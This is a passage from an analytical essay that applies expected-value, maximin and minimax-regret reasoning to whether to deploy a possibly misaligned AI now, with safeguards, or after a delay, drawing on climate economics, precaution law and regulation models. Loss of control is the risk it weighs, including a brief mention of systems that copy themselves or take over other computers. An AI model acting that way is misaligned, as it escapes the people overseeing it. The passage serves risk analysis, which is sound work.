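That threshold appears to be too high by one, because Nordhaus puts an index fitted to cumulative probabilities into a formula meant for probability densities. With that corrected, the average becomes infinite once risk aversion reaches the index itself. The index is about 2.4 for the worst falls, well inside the range of 1.5 to 4 that Pindyck reports for risk aversion from economic research. That estimate is very uncertain because it rests on few cases. So the historical record doesn't clearly rule out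 an infinite average, even in this milder model. The record also covers only national disasters, during which the rest of the world could still trade and send aid.

Nordhaus also argues that the uncertain quantity may have a physical limit. He infers from ice-core records that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by no more than about 12°C. Weitzman (2009) replies in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* that even if warming had a limit, the harm to human welfare would be bounded only by something like the value of civilisation.

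### Whether extinction limits the loss

A common reply to the theorem is that nothing can be infinitely bad, because the worst possible outcome is that everyone dies. In his version of this argument, Pindyck accepts that extra consumption becomes extremely valuable as people approach starvation, but sees no reason for its value to become infinite. If that value has any upper limit, its average is finite however fat the tail is.

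He also shows that a thin tail can then justify more caution than a fat one. Suppose the value of extra consumption stops rising once warming reaches 6°C. By Pindyck's formulas, its average is about 11 on the thin-tailed curve and 9 on the fat-tailed one, because the thin-tailed curve puts more probability on moderately bad outcomes. If the value stops rising only at 20°C, the averages are about 13 and 21. The same reversal can happen in the AI example. A Pareto distribution with an index of 1.2 and a thin-tailed exponential distribution, both starting at 1, can each give k a mean of 6, which favours safeguards. Capping k at 1,000 barely changes the exponential mean but lowers the Pareto mean to 4.7, so someone who uses the Pareto distribution would switch to deploying now.

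Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, calls infinity a "side show". His main concern is that the answer still depends on the limit, and nobody knows where to set it. In his 2009 model with η equal to 2, a society that values its survival at 100 times a year's consumption per person (roughly what studies of individual lives suggest) would give up about a third of its consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of destruction. At ten times that value, it would give up about 83%.

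The cap on k matters more when the tail is fatter. With a tail index of 1, raising the cap from 1,000 to 10,000 increases the mean only from 7.9 to 10.2, and safeguards remain the best choice. With an index of 0.5, the same change increases the mean from about 62 to 199, and the best choice switches from safeguards to delay. Pindyck is therefore right that a cap makes the mean finite. Weitzman is also right that the decision can still depend on the cap, but only when the tail is very fat.

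Extinction may not put a clear limit on losses. *On welfare frameworks and catastrophic climate risks* shows that some ways of combining individual welfare make a catastrophe infinitely bad for society even though it is finitely bad for each person. It also suggests that the usual methods in climate economics are poorly suited to catastrophes that change the size of the population, as extinction does.

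### Domination by tiny probabilities

Even when the average loss is finite, almost all of it can come from very unlikely outcomes. In the example, delay is best when the tail index is 1.01 and the mean of k is 101. If the chooser caps k at 1,000, the mean falls to 7.7 and safeguards become best. More than 90% of the average loss therefore comes from values of k above 1,000. At the base probabilities, the chance of a loss that large is about 1 in 107,000.

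The dependence on remote outcomes is much more extreme. Delay becomes the better choice again only when the cap exceeds about 10^157, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Nobody can describe a loss of that size or give a reason to believe in it, yet the argument for delay at this index fails without such losses.

Nordhaus makes the same objection using an asteroid. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, people should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of impact, even 1 in 10^1,000,000. Societies don't behave like this, and it is hard to see why they should. Treating a catastrophe as infinitely bad also violates the last of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, which removes part of the case for expected value.

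One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff. Weitzman objects that any cutoff is arbitrary, and that we shouldn't set a probability to zero just because it is small and uncertain. His objection is reasonable for a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster, but weaker when a decision depends on losses 10^157 times larger than expected.

Pindyck's more useful answer is that strong precautions against a near-existential threat are justified if there is a significant chance of disaster and a way to reduce it without giving up too much, even when losses don't have a fat tail. In the example with fixed losses, a roughly 5% chance of disaster was enough to favour safeguards.

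Pindyck adds that society faces many possible catastrophes at once. If there were twelve, and people would pay 10% of national income to avoid each one on its own, the total would be 120%. An argument that justifies almost unlimited spending on AI safety would justify the same spending on preventing engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and it would not help decide how to divide the money.

### Fat tails in benefits and in delay

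Weitzman's model limits how good the future can be but not how bad it can get. Without that upper limit, the same reasoning can support the opposite policy, as in the case where Growiec and Prettner gave the good outcome infinite value. If the benefits of deployment in the easy state also had a tail index of 1 or below, the expected value of deploying now would be undefined, because it would combine an infinite expected gain with an infinite expected loss.

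Delay can also have a fat tail. Suppose an aligned system could have prevented a war or a pandemic, and the losses from such events have a tail index of 1 or below. Delay would then have an expected value of minus infinity even if alignment were certain to be easy. Weitzman says that analysts should weigh the fat tails of proposed solutions, such as the escape of buried carbon dioxide, against the fat tail of the original problem. A fat tail therefore favours delay only if delay reduces overall exposure to extreme losses.

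Some critics, including Nordhaus, argue that society can avoid the worst outcomes by watching for trouble and correcting course. In climate policy, this means continuing to emit in the meantime. The AI equivalent is to deploy the system and withdraw it if problems appear. Weitzman replies that this works only when the harm can be reversed quickly. About 35% of any carbon dioxide added to the air remains after a century, and about 20% after a thousand years. If alignment turns out to be hard, widespread reliance on the system could be similarly slow to undo.

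### What an AI analyst could know about the tail

Weitzman suggests that the thickness of a tail depends on how much we know from past cases and from general principles that make extreme outcomes implausible. For asteroids, astronomers have records of orbits and collisions. For genetically modified crops, he argues that natural selection has already tried countless mutations, and that artificial ones rarely compete well in the wild. An analyst studying loss of control over AI has no record of past catastrophes and no comparable principle, so by this test AI resembles climate change more than asteroids.

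The lack of data would be a serious obstacle even if some catastrophes had already happened. The standard error of a Pareto index estimated from n cases is about the index divided by the square root of n, so distinguishing an index of 1.2 from an index of 1 by two standard errors would take about 144 catastrophes. Smaller incidents are more common, but using them would mean assuming that the largest losses follow the same pattern.

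In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that the difficulty begins even earlier, because analysts have not yet imagined many of the harms that advanced AI could cause. They warn against the "Lucretius problem", the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones. They propose that one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate the probability and cost of each. A US terrorism insurance programme already does something similar. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a fictional radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, specifying the street corner, the amount of caesium and the wind direction.

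Such exercises could replace an invented multiplier with estimates that experts can criticise. Carpenter and colleagues expect them to reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency, since a vague danger may seem less likely once someone has to spell out how it would happen. They accept that deep ambiguity would remain. Scenarios also cannot reveal the tail index, and analysts may inadvertently treat the worst scenario they write down as the maximum possible loss.

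Expected value is useful here only with some cap. Without one, an analyst who gives even a 1% chance to an index of 1 or below must conclude that the mean loss is infinite. A cap lets the analyst check how much the remaining uncertainty matters. If k is capped at 1,000 in the example, safeguards are best for any tail index between about 0.41 and 1.15. If the cap is a million, the range is about 0.77 to 1.22. An analyst who could place the index within the relevant range would not need to know its exact value, though the result would still depend on the 1% probability of hidden difficulty.

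## Maximin: guarding against the worst case

A chooser who follows maximin compares only the worst payoff of each option and takes the option whose worst payoff is best. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the rule in the 1930s and 1940s, drawing on game theory. The chooser acts as if an opponent will see the choice and then pick the state that does the most damage.

In the example, every option does worst in the hidden hard state. Deploying now loses 400 there, deploying with safeguards loses 160 and delaying loses 100, so the chooser delays. Maximin doesn't use probabilities, so the choice is the same whether the chance of hidden difficulty is 90% or one in a billion. It changes only if the chooser can rule out hidden difficulty altogether. The worst payoffs would then be -100 for deploying now, 60 for deploying with safeguards and 10 for delaying, so the chooser would deploy with safeguards.

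Maximin also requires little information about payoffs. The chooser has to rank outcomes from best to worst but doesn't have to say how much better one is than another. In the example, maximin favors delay for any positive value of the loss multiplier k, so the chooser can ignore the tail index that matters so much for expected value. But if k has no upper limit, no option has a worst payoff and maximin can't rank them.

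This simplicity can greatly reduce average value when hidden difficulty is unlikely. At the base probabilities, delaying is worth 68.6 points less on average than deploying now. Defenders of maximin have to explain when it is sensible to give up that much.

### When a worst-case rule makes sense

The best-known defence comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, talented or not. He argued that they would use maximin, and would therefore choose the rules that were best for whoever ended up worst off. Rawls recommended maximin only for unusual situations, and Gardiner (2006), in *A core precautionary principle*, used his description of those situations to work out when precaution is reasonable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*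 lists four conditions:

- Nobody can attach reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance, where people give up a little money to avoid a loss they could not bear. A reply, *There is no core to precaution* (2009), denies that his principle captures our intuitions about precaution. It argues that a few different practices from navigation capture them better, and that nobody can rank those practices as stronger or weaker. The reply may be right about what people mean by precaution, but Gardiner's conditions could still be good reasons to use maximin where they hold.

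For AI deployment, the lack of reliable probabilities is the easiest condition to grant. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, cite a forecasting study in which the 75th-percentile estimate of AI's extreme risks was about 100 times the 25th-percentile estimate. But someone without a reliable figure may still have a usable range. Suppose they are sure that the chance of hidden difficulty is between 10% and 40%, and the chance that safeguards suffice stays at 4%. Safeguards then have the highest expected value at every point in the range, so they don't need maximin to choose.

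It is much harder to say that the benefits of deployment are minor. Extra wealth may add little, as in Growiec and Prettner's model, but the extra years of life in Bostrom's model add a great deal.

The length of the delay matters too. Users who already have a good model lose little if a slightly better one arrives six months late. People would lose much more if developers held back a system that could cure major diseases, or held back all new systems for decades. In the example, the gains are not minor, since deploying now brings 100 in the easy state and delay brings only 20.

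The encyclopedia describes another reading of this condition, due to Aldred, on which some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. The condition could then hold even if the benefits of AI were large. This is plausible when the gains are money or convenience, but less so when they also include lives saved, unless extinction is a different kind of loss from a very large number of deaths. Many people believe it is, but showing this requires an argument about values, which maximin doesn't provide.

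Deployment could have unacceptable outcomes if loss of control is possible. But the minimum that maximin guarantees must also be acceptable, and in the example it is a loss of 100. Deploying now loses the same amount in the state where safeguards would have been enough, so few people would call the guarantee safe.

The threat also seems realistic enough to count. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers said AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. These opinions don't show how likely the catastrophe is, but they make it difficult to dismiss as fantasy. However, dismissing some threats as unrealistic looks like a judgment about probability, which maximin was supposed to avoid. Resnik, whose version of precaution the encyclopedia also discusses, replies that a threat's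 plausibility depends on scientific reasons, such as precedent and coherence with what we already know, and that a plausible threat may still be extremely unlikely. This separates plausibility from probability, but it also treats as plausible some threats that hardly anyone would give up much to avoid.

Even without probabilities, a chooser can compare how much maximin protects with how much it gives up. Choosing delay over immediate deployment improves the worst payoff by 300 and gives up 80 in the easy state. Choosing delay over safeguards improves the worst payoff by only 60, and gives up 60 in the easy state and 50 where safeguards suffice. In this example, the worst-case argument is therefore good against deploying now but weak against deploying with safeguards. Ranking the payoffs from best to worst is no longer enough for this comparison, because the chooser must also know how large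 the differences between them are.

### Precaution in law

Lawyers and governments usually discuss worst cases under the name of the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. A group of scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists went further in the 1998 Wingspread statement, which calls for precautionary measures and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity. Neither text mentions maximin, but philosophers have often used it to make the principle precise.

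Druzin and colleagues, who are law professors, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate the risk of human extinction from AI. The precautionary principle began in environmental law, but they point out that courts and treaties have since applied it to public health and other subjects. In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states must take precautions when evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". In 2009, the European Court of Human Rights relied partly on the principle when it ruled against Romania for failing to properly assess the dangers of an industrial site.

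Druzin and colleagues would also move the burden of proof to AI developers, who hold much of the relevant information. A developer could not put a system on the market until it fully understood the possible harms. They accept that this reading of precaution does not yet have enough international support, and in 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to infer from the precautionary approach that the burden of proof is reversed. A weaker reading merely permits states to restrict AI before they have proof of danger, but it would still help a government defend its restrictions against a claim under trade law.

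The main opposing argument is about costs and benefits. McGinnis, one of the critics Druzin and colleagues answer, holds that AI's benefits are certain and substantial, while experts disagree about whether any existential risk exists. He would postpone regulation until regulators know more. Castro and McLaughlin, two other critics, warn that exaggerated fears will lead to unnecessary barriers and slower growth.

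Druzin and colleagues reply that the treaties call for cost-effective measures, meaning the cheapest way to reach a goal, which is different from requiring total benefits to exceed total costs. They add that critics of precaution have misused the work of the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose book *Laws of Fear* is a standard source for the case against it. Sunstein rejects strong versions of the principle, but he makes an exception for possible catastrophes to which nobody can assign probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. For these, he favours a large margin of safety and proposes what he calls an Anti-Catastrophe Principle.

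This is a good answer to people who treat the lack of proof as a reason to do nothing, but it doesn't settle how much to do. Someone has to set the level of safety before a regulator can look for the way to reach it that gives up the least. In the example, safeguards keep the hidden-hard loss below 200 and give up 20 points in the easy state. Keeping that loss below 150 requires delay, which gives up 80. A regulator can hardly choose between those two limits without asking whether the extra safety is worth giving up another 60 points in the easy state. Sunstein's margin of safety leaves the same question open, because he doesn't say how large the margin should be.

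### Worst-case guarantees in economics

Economists have a more formal version of the worst-case approach, in which a regulator looks for the policy with the best guaranteed result. Koh and Sanguanmoo apply it to a firm developing a technology that may prove beneficial or harmful. The firm decides how far to scale up the technology and can't undo any step. It is less cautious than the regulator, perhaps because it bears only part of the harm or is racing against competitors. It also learns at least as much as the regulator along the way.

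The regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn, and may not know how much risk the firm will accept. It therefore judges each policy by its result under the worst combination of the two:

max over policies [ min over the firm's learning and preferences (regulator's expected payoff) ].

Koh and Sanguanmoo call the best policy by this standard an adaptive sandbox. The firm can scale the technology up to a limit without paying extra tax, but no further. The limit is where the regulator would stop if it controlled development itself and had only its own information, so the limit moves as the regulator learns more. Drug trials work in a broadly similar way, with companies testing a new drug on larger groups as results come in.

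The argument for the sandbox starts from the possibility that the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't. In that case, no policy could beat direct control by the regulator, so no policy can guarantee more than direct control would achieve. The sandbox guarantees at least that much. If the firm goes to the limit, it has done what the regulator would have done. If it stops early, the regulator would agree with that decision, because the firm is less cautious and better informed, yet still decided that going further wasn't worthwhile.

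Other policies can do badly because of what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and a dangerous one has a one-in-three chance of causing visible trouble at this stage. If nothing goes wrong, the chance the system is safe rises from 50% to 60%. A firm that needs 60% confidence carries on, although a regulator might want 90%. In the worst case, this repeats at every stage, with the firm growing just confident enough to take the next step. A tax that gives the firm the right incentives at the start doesn't prevent this, because the firm's beliefs change later.

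Small differences in caution can then have very large effects. In one of their examples, the regulator has a risk aversion of 2, on the same kind of scale as θ in the growth models. As the technology grows, the regulator's worst-case payoff levels off if the firm's risk aversion is 1.6 but falls without limit if it is 1.4. A hard cap on scale prevents this unlimited fall.

A sequel, *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), adds time to the model. People learn about a technology by scaling it up and also by waiting, since some side effects take time to appear. An adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm can have scaled the technology by each date, gives the best guarantee. The same result holds if waiting gives researchers time to make a dangerous technology safe. In both papers, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the proposed limit is the only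 policy that both gives the best guarantee against unknown learning and preferences and leaves the regulator no reason to replace it later.

These guarantees take the worst case only over the firm's learning and preferences. The firm and the regulator start with the same probability that the technology is harmful, and the regulator averages over it. A regulator who starts out thinking harm is very unlikely may set a high limit and let a dangerous system through. With the base probabilities in the example, such a regulator would allow deployment, while someone following maximin would delay. The two papers therefore support a capped, gradual release more than delay, and the regulator still needs a probability of hidden difficulty.

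Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say where the limits should be. In the first paper, they write that robustness is often a poor guide to policy, though an important one for risky technologies. In the second, they call the 2023 open letter asking for a pause in large AI experiments premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. That judgment may be correct, but it needs care because a run of development without disaster is the kind of evidence that produces weak optimism in their own model.

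### One unlikely state, and the option of never deploying

*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (Harsanyi, 1975) is the classic attack on maximin. Harsanyi imagines a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, and the plane might crash. Maximin therefore requires the New Yorker to take the bad job, no matter how safe the flight or how good the Chicago job. By the same reasoning, nobody should ever cross a street. Harsanyi thinks it is irrational to let a very unlikely event determine everything a person does. He adds that maximin leads to sensible choices only where maximising expected utility would do as well or almost as well.

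The example has the same problem. The chooser delays if there is a one-in-a-billion chance of hidden difficulty, however reassuring the test results, but not if the chance is zero, even though the two probabilities are almost the same.

A defender of maximin can reply that airlines and roads have accident records, so Gardiner's condition that probabilities be unreliable is not met in Harsanyi's cases. This is a fair reply to the cases but not to the whole objection, because someone may be unable to estimate a probability and still be sure it is below one in a million. Harsanyi, though, assumes that the chooser always has some probability to use, which is the point in dispute.

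*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) describes views between the two, which give the worst case extra weight without ignoring everything else. It argues that aversion to risk is a better basis for precaution than aversion to unknown probabilities. One simple way to give the worst case extra weight is to rank options by a weighted average of their expected value and their worst payoff. At the base probabilities, safeguards rank first if the worst payoff gets between about 4% and 49% of the weight. Delay ranks first only at weights above that range, which only an extremely cautious chooser would use.

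Delay can also have terrible worst cases, so maximin's recommendation depends on which disasters the analyst lists. Sunstein objected that strong precaution forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between, since any of them might end in disaster. Suppose the example had a fourth state, in which a pandemic breaks out that the system could have stopped. If delay led to a loss of more than 160 in that state, and safeguards did no worse there than in their current worst case, maximin would switch from delay to safeguards.

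Maximin's choice also depends on how finely the chooser divides the states. Suppose the -100 for delay is an average. In three cases out of four, the extra testing finds the fault and nothing is lost. In the fourth, it finds nothing and the loss is 400. If the chooser lists these as separate states and safeguards lose 160 in both, the worst payoff for delay becomes -400 and maximin favours safeguards, though the expected values haven't changed. Someone else could divide the -160 for safeguards in a similar way and reverse the result again.

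The last problem appears when the chooser can cancel the system for good. Cancelling is worth -5 in every state, so its worst payoff is better than the -100 for delay, and a chooser who follows maximin never deploys. The same applies to any other system whose deployment could turn out worse than -5, however much good it would probably do.

A defender of Gardiner's conditions can say that maximin doesn't apply here, because people care a great deal about the difference between -5 and 80. That seems right, but it leaves the chooser without a rule. If cancelling removes the danger, delay is the maximin choice only when the chooser hasn't included cancelling among the options.

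## Minimax regret: limiting the largest mistake

Maximin ignores what a cautious choice gives up. Minimax regret counts it, because the chooser compares each option with the best available option for the state that turns out to be true. The gap between the two is the option's regret in that state, and the chooser takes the option whose largest regret is smallest:

min over options [ max over states (best payoff in that state − option's payoff in that state) ].

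In the easy state of the example, deploying now has the highest value, 100. Delaying has a value of 20, so its regret is 80. In the hidden hard state, delaying has the highest value, -100. Deploying now has a value of -400, so its regret is 300. The other regrets are calculated the same way.

| Option | Easy | Safeguards suffice | Hidden hard | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Deploy now | 0 | 160 | 300 | 300 |
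| Deploy with safeguards | 20 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Delay | 80 | 50 | 0 | 80 |

The chooser deploys with safeguards because that option is never more than 60 points worse than the best one. Delay is 80 points worse than the best option in the easy state, so the chooser rejects it, although that gap wouldn't affect a maximin choice.

### The case for counting regret

The statistician Leonard Savage introduced minimax regret in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). According to *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism* (Parmigiani, 1992), Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic" three years later but argued that this complaint did not apply to minimax regret. Part of the complaint is that maximin can lead people to ignore good evidence.

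Suppose a developer has a new test, and will deploy with safeguards if the system passes and delay if it fails. The test catches half of the dangerous systems in the hidden hard state and wrongly fails 10% of systems in the other two states. In the hidden hard state, following the test gives -130 on average, which is worse than the -100 from always delaying. A maximin chooser therefore ignores this test, and would ignore any test that ever misses a dangerous system. But following the test cuts the largest average regret to 30, half the figure for safeguards without a test, so a minimax-regret chooser uses it.

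*Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) reaches a similar result for a planner who knows how well the present policy works but has only partial evidence about a new one. Under maximin, the planner keeps the present policy whatever the evidence, while under minimax regret the planner switches if enough people prefer the new one. But Savage's defence does not always hold, as Parmigiani gives an example in which minimax regret is ultrapessimistic in Savage's sense and maximin is not.

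The economist Charles Manski makes a more practical case in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026). In an ordinary statistical test, the researcher caps the chance of one kind of error, often at 5%, and limits the other less strictly, without considering how much harm either would do. Manski measures both by regret, which is the chance of choosing wrongly multiplied by the resulting loss. This puts releasing a dangerous system and withholding a safe one on the same scale. The regulator also doesn't need to assign a probability to hidden difficulty, which helps when the parties cannot agree on one. But they must agree on the size of the payoffs, whereas maximin requires only a ranking.

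Planners of public infrastructure have another reason to use regret. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, describe a disaster in which all options do terribly and differ only slightly. Suppose the example had a state in which a rival's system causes a catastrophe whatever the chooser does, worth -1,000 after deploying now and -1,001 after either of the other choices. Maximin would then favour deploying now, because its worst outcome is one point better. The largest regret in that state is only 1, so a minimax-regret chooser would still use safeguards. Any harm that is the same for every option cancels out when regret is calculated, so planners don't have to estimate it.

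Anderson and Zachary also compared minimax regret with the worst-case rule on random problems with three options, two equally likely states and costs between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.329 under minimax regret and 0.343 under the worst-case rule. This advantage is small, and the problems do not resemble AI deployment. The operator of Britain's electricity grid has used minimax regret, under the name "least worst regret", to choose each year which parts of the network to reinforce.

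### Mixing safeguards with delay

A chooser who can mix options can reduce the largest regret below 60. Let q be the share of the decision that goes to safeguards, with the rest going to delay. Regret is 80 − 60q in the easy state, 50(1 − q) where safeguards suffice and 60q in the hidden hard state. When q is two thirds, regret is 40 in both the easy and hidden hard states and about 17 where safeguards suffice. No mix of the three options does better, and giving any share to immediate deployment raises the largest regret.

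The argument for mixing deployment and delay is the same as the argument for diversification. A regulator who always delays cannot release a dangerous system, but forgoes the full benefit of a safe one. Mixing exposes the regulator to both errors but makes each smaller. It does not help someone maximising expected value, because an average of two options cannot beat the better one. A maximin chooser in the example would also stay with delay, because more deployment means a larger loss in the hidden hard state.

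One way to mix release and delay is to draw lots. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, explains that choosing at random can lower the largest regret, when regret is averaged over the possible results of the draw. After the draw, the developer has either released the system or delayed it, and may still have a regret of 60 or 80. A regulator also seems unlikely to defend a lottery over a dangerous technology.

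The other way is to divide the release itself, by admitting some users or regions and making the rest wait. Malladi (2020), in *Judged in Hindsight*, shows why a regulator might do this. The regulator knows the range of values a product could turn out to have, but not their probabilities, and expects critics to judge the decision once the truth comes out. They will complain about a harmful product in proportion to how widely the regulator approved it, and about a good one in proportion to how much the regulator held it back. If v₀ is the value of the status quo, m the best value the product could have and l the worst, the extent of approval that minimises the largest regret is

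(m − v₀) / (m − l),

provided that v₀ lies between l and m. In the example, treat delay as the status quo and the release with safeguards as the product. Compared with delay, safeguards gain at most 60 and lose at most 60, so the regulator approves half of the release. A regulator who maximised expected value or followed maximin would do just as well with full approval or none.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's case for gradual release depended on what the firm and regulator learn during the release. Malladi finds a case for partial approval even when nobody learns anything, and uses it to explain long delays at the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency has taken between a week and 82 months to review drugs after companies submitted all their evidence, although it eventually approved nearly all of them. A former FDA scientist recalled being ready to recommend a new insulin after four months. His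 supervisor refused, because people would say they had rushed it if anything later went wrong.

Minimax regret plausibly describes how officials who fear blame make decisions, but that doesn't show that the public benefits. The rule gives the right answer for the public only if critics punish mistakes in proportion to the harm those mistakes cause.

Malladi also considers firms that can hide their failed tests. When critics count the cost of regulation as well as its mistakes, the regulator gives limited approval even to a firm with no evidence. Better firms then have to pay for less testing to set themselves apart. In some cases the regulator withholds full approval however good the evidence is, and waits for the truth to emerge.

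### Catastrophes that cannot be divided

Partial release reduces regret only if a smaller release does less harm. That assumption is reasonable for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice or fraud. It is much less reasonable for loss of control, because a system that can copy itself or take over other computers may need only one opportunity.

Suppose that in the hidden hard state any release with safeguards, however small, does the full damage of -160, while the benefits in the other states still grow with the number of users. Regret in the hidden hard state is then 60 for every release, and the largest regret cannot fall below 60. Releasing to two thirds of users would be no safer than releasing to everyone and would bring smaller benefits, so the choice is again between releasing to everyone and releasing to no one.

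A lottery over the whole release would still lower the average regret to 40, because it gives a one-in-three chance of no release. But this protection disappears when many developers make the same choice separately. If ten developers each ran this lottery, the chance of all ten delaying would be about 1 in 59,000.

Spreading a release over time has a similar weakness. It helps if early users reveal the fault while someone can still withdraw the system. In the hidden hard state, ordinary use looks reassuring until late, so a small first stage may only postpone the catastrophe. Malladi assumes that the truth comes out whatever the regulator decides, for example because another country has approved the drug. When a catastrophe would affect everyone, there may be no unaffected country to learn from.

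### How the list of options changes the choice

The most common complaint about minimax regret is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose the chooser in the example can also cancel the system permanently, for a payoff of -5 in every state. This raises the best payoff in the hidden hard state from -100 to -5, which adds 95 points of regret to every other option there. Delay now has the smallest maximum regret, at 95, so adding the option to cancel makes the chooser switch from safeguards to delay.

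Adding a different option has the opposite effect. A reckless release, with even the existing protections removed, might be worth 400 in the easy state and -400 in the other two. With this option on the list instead of cancelling, the chooser deploys now.

| Option | Original list | With cancelling added | With reckless release added |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deploy now | 300 | 395 | 300 |
| Deploy with safeguards | 60 | 155 | 320 |
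| Delay | 80 | 95 | 380 |
| Added option | – | 105 | 460 |
| Choice | Safeguards | Delay | Deploy now |

Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the sole best in at least one state, adding the right extra option will make it the minimax-regret choice. All three original options meet that condition. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms competing for a contract could exploit this by submitting proposals they don't expect to win. In AI policy, a company that wanted to release a system could do the same by proposing a reckless plan, and an opponent of the release could do so by proposing a permanent ban.

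Comparing options two at a time can also give a different answer from comparing them all together. If the only options are cancelling and delay, their largest regrets are 25 and 95, so the chooser cancels. Cancelling also has a lower largest regret than safeguards (85 against 155) and deploying now (105 against 395) when compared with each separately. But when all four options are available, the chooser delays. Anderson and Zachary show that in other cases pairwise preferences form a cycle.

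Mixing does not help. When cancelling is an option, the best mix is about 44% safeguards and 56% cancelling. It no longer includes delay, and its largest regret is about 68.

Manski (2011), in *Actualist rationality*, replies that people need to choose reasonably from the options they really have, and have no reason to be consistent across lists they will never face. Manski adds that circular preferences are clearly wrong only when one option is at least as good as another in every state. This is a good answer for someone whose options are settled, but it is less helpful for AI deployment, where people disagree about whether a company could really cancel a system, or whether cancelling would achieve anything if rivals carried on. Under minimax regret, whether a disputed option counts as available can determine the choice among the others, even when everyone agrees that the disputed option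 should not be chosen.

Another reply is that cancelling is relevant, because it shows that 95 of the 100 points lost by delaying were avoidable. The economist Jörg Stoye has listed conditions that only minimax regret satisfies together. One of them, as Anderson and Zachary describe it, is that a new option cannot change the choice between the old ones if some old option is at least as good in every state. The reckless release is far better than anything else in the easy state, so under this condition it can still change the choice.

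Some changes to the rule make it harder to manipulate. One is to compare each option with the median payoff in a state instead of the best, which Anderson and Zachary find less sensitive to extreme additions. In the example, this version favours safeguards both on the original list and after someone adds the reckless release, but adding the cancel option produces a tie between safeguards and delay. Anderson and Zachary also prove that a rule that combines ordinary regrets in a smooth, consistent way can avoid the problem completely only if it is equivalent to maximising expected value with some set of probabilities.

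### A few extreme states decide the result

Any listed state can determine the minimax regret choice, but only a few do. In the example, the choice of safeguards depends on the regrets of 60 in the hidden hard state and 80 in the easy state, so deleting the state where safeguards suffice would not change it. Anderson and Zachary prove that when a planner sets n continuous quantities, such as the capacity of n power lines, at most n + 1 states determine the answer under fairly general conditions. They conclude that planners often replace arbitrary probabilities with a similarly arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

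Minimax regret is sensitive to how bad the worst case is assumed to be. Multiplying the hidden-hard payoffs by the loss multiplier k raises the largest regret of safeguards to 60k, while that of delay stays at 80, so the minimax-regret choice switches to delay once k passes about 1.33. An analyst who imagined a catastrophe just over a third worse than the one in the table would therefore change the decision, however unlikely that catastrophe was. At the base probabilities, someone maximising expected value would switch to delay only when the average of k reached about 98.

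A state missing from the list has no influence on the choice. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that decision theory deals with "known unknowns", so the chooser has to specify the possible states in advance. This limits every rule that uses a table, but an omission can matter more under a rule like minimax regret, where one state can determine the choice.

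Anderson and Zachary suggest grouping extreme scenarios around a few core ones and setting an upper limit on how likely the extremes are. Suppose an analyst adds a version of the hidden hard state in which all losses are three times as large. Safeguards then have a regret of 180, and the chooser delays. But if everyone agrees that at most one in ten cases of hidden difficulty would be that bad, the average regret is at most 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 180 = 72, and the chooser keeps the safeguards. The parties still don't need a probability for hidden difficulty itself, only a limit on how often it would take the extreme form.

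*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) makes a similar compromise in climate policy. It takes 100 model structures from published research, averages over the uncertain parameters within each one, and then applies minimax regret across the structures. The averaging keeps one extreme parameter value from determining the policy, though one extreme structure still could. Each payoff in the example table is likewise an average within its state.

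### Choosing safety spending before knowing what works

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, applies minimax regret to a related decision. Before anyone knows how well safety research works, a regulator must set how a leading AI lab divides its computing power among making models more capable, making them safer and serving customers.

Gan calibrates the model to a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that example, AI takes 18 months to advance from automating coding to outperforming top human experts. If 50% of computing power goes to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, the chance of permanently losing control of AI is 75%. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut this chance to 40%. These figures are judgments, and the risks the model calculates from them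 are not forecasts.

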